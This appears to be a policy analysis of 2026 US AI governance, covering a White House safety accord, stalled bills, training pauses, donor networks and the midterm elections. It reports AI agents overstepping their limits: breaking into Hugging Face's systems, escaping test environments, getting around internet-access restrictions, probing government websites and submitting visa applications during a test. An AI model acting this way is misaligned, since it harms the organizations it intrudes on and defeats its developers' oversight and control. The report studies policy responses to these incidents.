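Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week. That promise and the limits on military use come from different policies, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for the change. The coincidence shows that timing alone is weak evidence that government pressure caused a company to change its rules.

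### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 the administration moved back toward oversight with its order on voluntary review before release. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, though praising a voluntary program committed them to little. Senator Warner also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the day after the order. OpenAI had almost certainly started writing it earlier, so here too the timing doesn't show what caused what.

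AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, then entered other organizations' computer systems in a series of incidents. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own at the end of July and a fourth in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta's models had also reached beyond their test environments.

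| Date in 2026 | What companies did | What officials and campaigners did |
|---|---|---|
| July 16–30 | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose incidents | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| Early August | Meta discloses an incident | The White House meets the leading developers |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | California's attorney general opens an investigation during the month |
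| August 31 | Anthropic reports pausing its riskier training | |
| Early September | OpenAI asks Congress for binding rules | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| September 12 | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon promises the same | |
| September 16 | | Twenty organizations ask the Senate for binding standards |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses more of its training | |
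| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Cruz blocks the AI safety board bill |
| September 30 | | An FTC official confirms an inquiry into several developers |

The pauses were probably the most expensive precautions any developer took that summer. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI suspended the training that prepares its newest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

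No law required these pauses, and they began before Hawley's investigation. The immediate cause of each was almost certainly the company's own incidents, since a developer that doesn't understand how its agents escaped has a practical reason to stop. News reports also tied OpenAI's September pause to incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

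Pressure may still have contributed. The California investigation began the same month as OpenAI's first pause, and a company can act because it expects a demand. Some of the pressure was also not public at first. Reuters learned of the FTC's inquiry from an official on September 30, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the companies knew about the inquiry, they paused training while a regulator was examining them, and the pressure began earlier than the public timeline shows.

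### Who asked for evaluators?

Employees also pressed the companies, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman then said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

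It makes sense for a company to admit evaluators on its own but not to slow down on its own, because the first gives up only some secrecy and staff time, while the second could lose it customers. Companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree with each other to limit what they produce. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that the laboratories could work together on safety, as Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

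Altman's promise is a fairly clear case of one company's pledge prompting another's. He was responding to a rival, although both men knew the Senate was negotiating a safety bill. The two companies also compete for researchers, and an employee who had signed the letter would have noticed if only one of them let evaluators in.

These pledges didn't satisfy campaigners. Four days after the essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The groups called the recent promises of transparency "a step forward", but complained that the companies decide how far such promises go. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group.

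The experiments mentioned earlier found that voluntary programs can weaken support for strict rules, but the companies in those experiments had not recently admitted to breaking into other people's computers. These groups also already had staff, money and new incidents to write about, so the pledges gave them little reason to stop.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

On September 29, a few hours before the White House released the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had "pared down" the bill as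 far as possible. Its 30-day deadline for reporting ordinary incidents was twice as long as California's.

Roll Call reported that Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

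The executives who signed the accord that day had little reason to fear this bill, because it didn't yet have a number and one objection was enough to stop it. A more credible threat came from Cruz himself, who was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Hawley, a Republican, also called that day for mandatory testing before release. Support from the majority party made some kind of law more plausible than it had been in 2025.

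House Democrats' request for incident reports within 48 hours had no legal force either, which would make it a good test of whether pressure works without a law. No statute sets such a short general deadline, so a developer that started meeting it would clearly be doing more than the law requires.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page of text plus signatures. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. Each company should have four layers of control:

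1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

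The signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the layers, though Republic World describes them as requirements. Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies, writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a sentence. He finds the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. His reading is a little too harsh, because near the end the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is the closest the accord comes to a promise about conduct.

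Martin compares the accord with the legal test for the agreements he used to negotiate, which had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The promise of an auditor does poorly on this test. A company could hire an auditor without naming it. The findings go to the company's own board, and nobody outside can make the board act on them. The accord also set no deadline for any of the four layers and no penalty for skipping one.

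| | White House commitments, 2023 | Coalition letter, September 16, 2026 | Warner's bill | Accord, September 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | Each company | The government | A federal safety board | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Outside checks | Testing before release, partly by independent experts | Mandatory independent audits | Access for the board 45 days before release | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
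| Sharing information | With governments and other companies, plus public reports | Transparent evaluations | Incident reports to the government | Reports to the company's board |
| Link to later law | The promises last until regulation replaces them | Asks for a binding law | Would itself be the law | Codification "may make sense" over time |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Enforceable standards | Enforceable standards | None |

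Martin considers the 2023 commitments more detailed than the accord. They also did more for the public, since none of the accord's four layers obliges a company to publish anything or tell the government about an incident. But the accord goes further in asking companies to monitor models during training and after release, not only to test them beforehand, and in making directors responsible for fixing what auditors find. The sentence about hacking shows how strongly the incidents influenced the text. Lawmakers' demands are harder to find. The accord omits the coalition's requests for government standards and for protection of state laws. Of their requests, only the audit remains, and Amodei and Altman had more or less already promised that.

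Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the accord much as the theory of forestalling predicts. After the meeting, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. But he had not been pushing for a law beforehand, so the accord may only have given him something convenient to say.

The line on codification may eventually matter more. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". A company would have no need to describe a law unless it expected one, and it would then want that law to contain these four layers. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, told reporters that Congress could find out what "self-imposed regs" the industry could work with and perhaps turn them into a certification, which would be codification on the companies' terms. Still, the sentence committed the signatories to nothing and let each of them support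 regulation in general without endorsing any bill.

Several commentators thought the accord would need a law to back it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued for binding enforcement or federal oversight, the same lesson researchers drew from Responsible Care. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, calling it "a significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of review, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

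### From accord to deadlines

The administration set up a task force to carry out the accord, and another incident soon prompted its first action (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

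On December 3, a month after the election, the task force's leaders and the six companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet and review compliance by January 31 as well.

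Under these dates, an auditor may start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is also no date for finishing an audit and still no penalty. Even so, the deadline makes the promise easier to check, because on January 1 anyone can ask the six companies whether they have an auditor.

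The White House named no auditors when it announced the dates, and it is unclear which signatories had already chosen one. The companies also differ in how much oversight they already had. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and an outside party already checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no audit at Google DeepMind and neither an audit nor an oversight body at xAI. Any change the accord causes should be easiest to see at those two companies.

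The election may not explain the December deadlines, even though the Democrats had just won both chambers. The task force had existed for only a few weeks before the vote and would have needed to set dates at some point whoever won.

### How to separate the causes

Every large American developer faced the same bills in Congress in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed incidents, paused training. Google was not among the three companies on Mascellino's list and is not publicly known to have paused. This suggests that the incidents did more than the bills to prompt the pauses.

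The comparison is flawed because OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two companies preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could have pushed them in either direction. Anthropic's leaked filing showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to Martin. Martin argues that a company will move money and computing power to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on better models. Meta's case reduces the problem a little, because Meta disclosed an incident when its shares were already trading. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, which again points to the incidents as an explanation.

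| Possible cause | Companies it affects most | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a federal law | All American developers | The same company before and after a bill dies for reasons unrelated to AI |
| An investigation | OpenAI, and others the FTC is examining | Companies with similar incidents, only some of them under investigation |
| The company's own incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Developers without a known incident |
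| A rival's promise | Close competitors | Whether a company matches a pledge within days, and drops it when the rival does |
| Staff | Companies where many employees signed the letter | Companies where few did |
| A share offering | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same company before and after the sale, and developers with listed shares |
| The accord | The six signatories | Companies that attended the meeting but didn't sign |

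The last comparison may soon be possible. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies develop AI models and had made the 2023 commitments. Suppose that by February 2027 the signatories have raised their average number of layers in place from two to four, while Microsoft and Amazon have gone from two to three. One of the signatories' two added layers would then be attributed to the accord, and the other to whatever affected all the companies.

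That calculation assumes both groups would have changed equally without the accord. They might not have, since three of the signatories had incidents to answer for, and Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from other products. Comparing only Google with Microsoft would be fairer but would leave one company in each group.

The order in which a company makes changes could help researchers infer its motives. An engineer who wants to stop the next escape will fix the test environment first, even if nobody outside hears about it, while a company that mainly wants to impress Congress will start with an announcement. The embedded evaluators could distinguish these motives if the companies let them publish the date of each change.

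## How do elections change the timing and content of laws and promises?

Lau and colleagues report that on November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. An election can affect AI laws and promises by setting a deadline for unfinished bills, replacing the officials who make and enforce rules, showing politicians what voters care about, and letting donors reward or punish candidates.

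### A July bill and a January deadline

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). To become law in this Congress, it would have to get through four steps:

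1. The committee approves it, or House leaders bring it to the floor without waiting for the committee.
2. The House passes it.
3. The Senate passes the same text, which normally takes 60 votes to end debate.
4. The president signs it.

Congress ends on January 3, but it would have to send Lieu's bill to the White House by about December 22 to rule out a pocket veto. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and can kill it by doing nothing if Congress adjourns during that time. If the bill had an even chance at each of the four steps, its overall chance would be 1 in 16.

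Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session. But Republicans control the House schedule until Democrats take over in January, when Lieu becomes caucus chair, their fourth-highest House post. A Republican who wants a mild law has a reason to settle before then, while a Democrat may prefer to wait for the new majority. Waiting means introducing the bill again and repeating every step. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, face the same choice.

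In California, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by a set deadline, so he can't block it by ignoring it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline, and signed SB 53 on the same date a year later. He had to decide in time, but the deadline doesn't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. In New York, Governor Hochul used her power to sign or veto the RAISE Act to get it amended. Legislators who refused her changes would have risked a veto and another year of work.

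Newsom could not run again in 2026, so the AI bills he signed that September were among the last he would sign or veto. Supporters of a bill have a reason to pass it while the governor is someone whose views they know.

### What a new president can undo

President Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, without needing a vote in Congress or a court ruling. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Biden's administration had urged lawmakers to follow the order with policies of their own. But Congress never wrote the order's reporting duty into law.

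Democrats controlled the Senate for all but the last weeks of that period, but their majority did not produce an AI law. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, organized nine closed-door forums on AI, at which senators met technology executives and others. Bills on deceptive political advertising, high-risk AI systems and privacy then failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy contributed to the failure, because neither the press nor the public learned enough to push for the bills. Republicans held the House, so open hearings might not have been enough.

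Some of the content of Biden's order outlasted it. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. The leading companies also kept publishing the safety frameworks they had started under Biden, although they later loosened some of them. But a developer that expects the next president to revoke an order has little reason to build an expensive compliance system for it.

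Turnover doesn't explain every reversal. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary review of models before release, which restored a small part of what he had abolished. No federal election had taken place since he took office 17 months earlier, so something else must have changed his mind, perhaps the abilities of the newest models.

The 2026 elections also changed who enforces state law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of those five states has a frontier law like California's. Without waiting for new legislation, their new attorneys general could still use general consumer laws against a developer, much as California's did when he sued OpenAI.

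### Two networks of donors

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily to influence AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. A few months later, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to back candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit.

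| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
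| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Choice of races | Many candidates, mostly in safe seats in the general election | Fewer candidates, with its largest sum in a contested primary |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks' own totals are higher, adding up to $117 million. The difference may include state races and advertising that doesn't name a candidate.

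It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's money went into campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of the network, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit associated with Public First from spending Anthropic's millions on elections. The restriction may make little difference if Anthropic's gift pays for other work and frees other donations for campaigns.

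Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The New York primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

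Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't clearly rejected regulation. It isn't certain that the attack decided the race, because Bores lost despite having almost twice as much super PAC money on his side. The attack may have helped him early on. He was far from the front of a crowded field when the network chose him as its first target in November 2025, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attention had boosted his campaign.

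Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future may have wanted to influence other legislators as much as to defeat Bores. Its model is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, partly to punish candidates who wanted rules its donors opposed. A state senator who saw $8 million spent against the author of one AI law may decide not to write one. This effect is very hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. The spending didn't stop Obernolte and Trahan from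 introducing the FRONTIER Act the following month.

### Why did the networks avoid close races?

Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge's analysis. Campaign finance experts told Sledge this was because the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. The Leading the Future network, however, considers primaries a better investment because money there can make a candidate known and influence the candidate's approach to AI, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

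Both explanations could be right. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, so a shortage of money was not the reason. It may be saving the money for 2028, when it intends to spend again.

The network's one large late expenditure was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

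### What does a win rate measure?

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates depend mostly on which candidates the networks chose. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. On average, 42 would then have won without its help, one more than actually did. The true odds are unknown, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

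The national swing to Democrats also affected the rates. Public First backed several Republicans who lost, and they might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

A network can gain influence without changing who wins, since a member of Congress in a safe seat may still agree to meet a large donor. Leading the Future also has an easier task than its rival, because 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." The win rate also counts only candidates the network supported, so it leaves out the network's best-known success, the defeat of Bores.

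Winners may also ignore their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. A better measure would compare votes on an AI bill by members of the same party who had similar districts and earlier records, where only some had the network's help. Even then, the networks may have picked people who were already inclined to agree with them.

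The most useful winners Public First backed may be Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Wiener has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for violations and protection for whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring. As new members, they will have little power over when bills are considered, but they know how to draft AI laws and which objections to expect. Their success may encourage other ambitious state legislators to sponsor AI bills, although Bores's defeat shows that this is risky.

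### Did voters ask for frontier safety rules?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring gives the combined figure, 56%, but describes the factor as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar finding about "AI data centers".

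If the question asked about AI and data centers together, someone angry about electricity bills gave the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of an AI model, so the answers are weak evidence of views on frontier safety. If it asked only about AI data centers, they are even weaker evidence.

Most people who dislike data centers seem to have local reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed having a data center built in their community. Asked to explain the opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and some of those were probably not thinking of catastrophic risks. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centers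 in November, but a safety framework or an audit would not address concerns about water, noise or electricity.

The size of the national swing makes AI's contribution even harder to find. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that people who thought the economy was bad favored Democrats. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in which roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their vote, while fewer said the same of AI data centers. Respondents were split on which party would handle AI better. If AI had done much to produce the Democratic victory, Democrats would probably have led on the issue.

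These polls may not be independent of one another, because the Associated Press, CBS and NBC all sponsored the larger survey.

The August survey somewhat supports the view that the issue helped Democrats. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote for a Democrat, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have turned against data centers because candidates they already liked opposed them. A better test would compare Democrats in similar districts. For example, if those who ignored AI gained five points and those who campaigned on it gained six, the issue could explain about one point.

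Pollsters have also asked about AI rules directly. Gold reported that in a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These polls are much better evidence that people support safety rules, but they don't show that many people vote based on the issue.

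Voter attention can change a politician's position whether or not it decides an election. Texas governor Greg Abbott had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some. Abbott still lost to a Democrat, who criticized the pause as being "in name only".

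Some Democrats are already treating the result as a mandate. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that Congress would "need to plant new forests" for the paper. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, called the result an early tremor of a bigger "AI earthquake". If enough legislators believe voters want AI regulation, the threat of a law grows even if they have misread the polls.

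### What could the next Congress pass?

By early December, Democrats had many proposals but no agreement on which ideas belonged in a final bill.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Set federal safety standards and require an independent audit before a covered model's release | A statement of six principles |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let DHS order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after an incident | In a House committee |
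| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |

Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its former chair, which makes her framework especially important. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists her six principles, which cover enforceable standards, continuous testing, transparency, public-private partnerships, protection for children and workers, and international cooperation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write standards addressing weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit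 confirmed that it met the standards. In June, OpenAI opposed government approval before release, and it might object to this requirement too, even though an auditor rather than an official would assess the model.

Lieu's bill is narrower, covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

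Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar wrote the superintelligence ban. Their definition refers to abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured computer systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. AI agents had already broken into secured systems when the bill appeared, so the ban could cover some existing models, depending on how many of the criteria a model must meet. Covering them would make the ban much harder to pass.

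Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer won reelection as leader on December 1 without saying what he thought of the idea. Cruz, whose Commerce Committee now handles much of the subject, said taking it away from the committee "makes no sense". In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel. Some incoming House committee leaders, however, were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

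A new committee could spare sponsors from negotiating with several chairs, each of whom can delay a bill. But it would have to find members and staff and agree on its powers before it could do much, and a two-year Congress leaves little time for that.

Whoever writes the bill will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. These counts assume that every Democrat supports the bill, Democrats still hold 259 House seats and every member votes. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, but he blocked Warner's safety board in September.

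Mandatory incident reporting may have the best chance of passing. Cantwell, Lieu and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want it, and OpenAI asked for it in September. It also burdens a careful company less than a ban or a delay to a release. The main obstacle may be that many Republicans would insist on limiting state laws in return.

The 2028 presidential election could make a federal AI law more or less likely. Hickenlooper told Schumer and Van Hollen that Democrats had "a two-year audition" to show they could deliver on AI safety and two other priorities. That is a reason to compromise on a modest law, but if Democrats want a campaign issue, they may prefer to send Trump a strict bill and let him veto it. Republicans have a similar choice between a law they can claim credit for and a fight over regulation.

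A veto therefore doesn't end the threat of a law for a frontier developer. If the developer sees a 15% chance of a strict law in this Congress and a 50% chance after a new president takes office in January 2029, it may still benefit from regulating itself now to influence the later decision.

### Do companies time their promises to elections?

Every American company knows the date of the next federal election years in advance. If developers made promises to influence voters or candidates, more of those promises should appear shortly before an election. Their main joint or matching promises so far followed this calendar:

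| Promise | Date | Time until the next US federal election |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | More than 15 months |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | More than 5 months |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with the US institute | August 2024 | Just over 2 months |
| Signing of the EU code | Summer 2025 | More than a year |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | About 7 weeks |
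| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | 5 weeks |

Two of the six promises fell within two months of an election. Federal elections come every two years, so if companies did not time their promises around them, about one promise in twelve would be expected to fall that close. The two promises are weak evidence of a pattern, however, because they came in the same month and followed the same security incidents, which makes them closer to one event than two. The result also depends on the two-month cutoff. A three-month cutoff would add the 2024 testing agreements, and a one-month cutoff would leave no promises at all.

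Several of the dates have simpler explanations than elections. The Seoul commitments came at a summit, and the companies signed the EU code around the time the AI Act's duties took effect.

The two best-known retreats from voluntary commitments both happened months away from a federal election. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals 19 months before the midterms, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause about eight months before them. The companies might have chosen these times because they feared voters, but the timing could also have had nothing to do with elections.

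Companies' behavior after an election could reveal more about why they make promises. If the six signatories had joined the accord only to get through the campaign, they should have lost interest once it was over, but they agreed to deadlines on December 3. This is weak evidence that they had other motives, because the Democratic victory had made a law more likely and so gave them a new reason to keep their promises. An election that made a law less likely would be a better test. Trump's victory in 2024 did so, but new competition from DeepSeek soon afterward makes its effect hard to isolate.

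The politicians may also have chosen the date. Trump hosted the signing of the accord five weeks before an election in which his party was defending both chambers. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and a public agreement on safety gave him an answer to critics without a new law. The companies may simply have accepted his invitation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can ask for the emails in which the White House and the companies arranged the ceremony, including any that explain why they held it in September.
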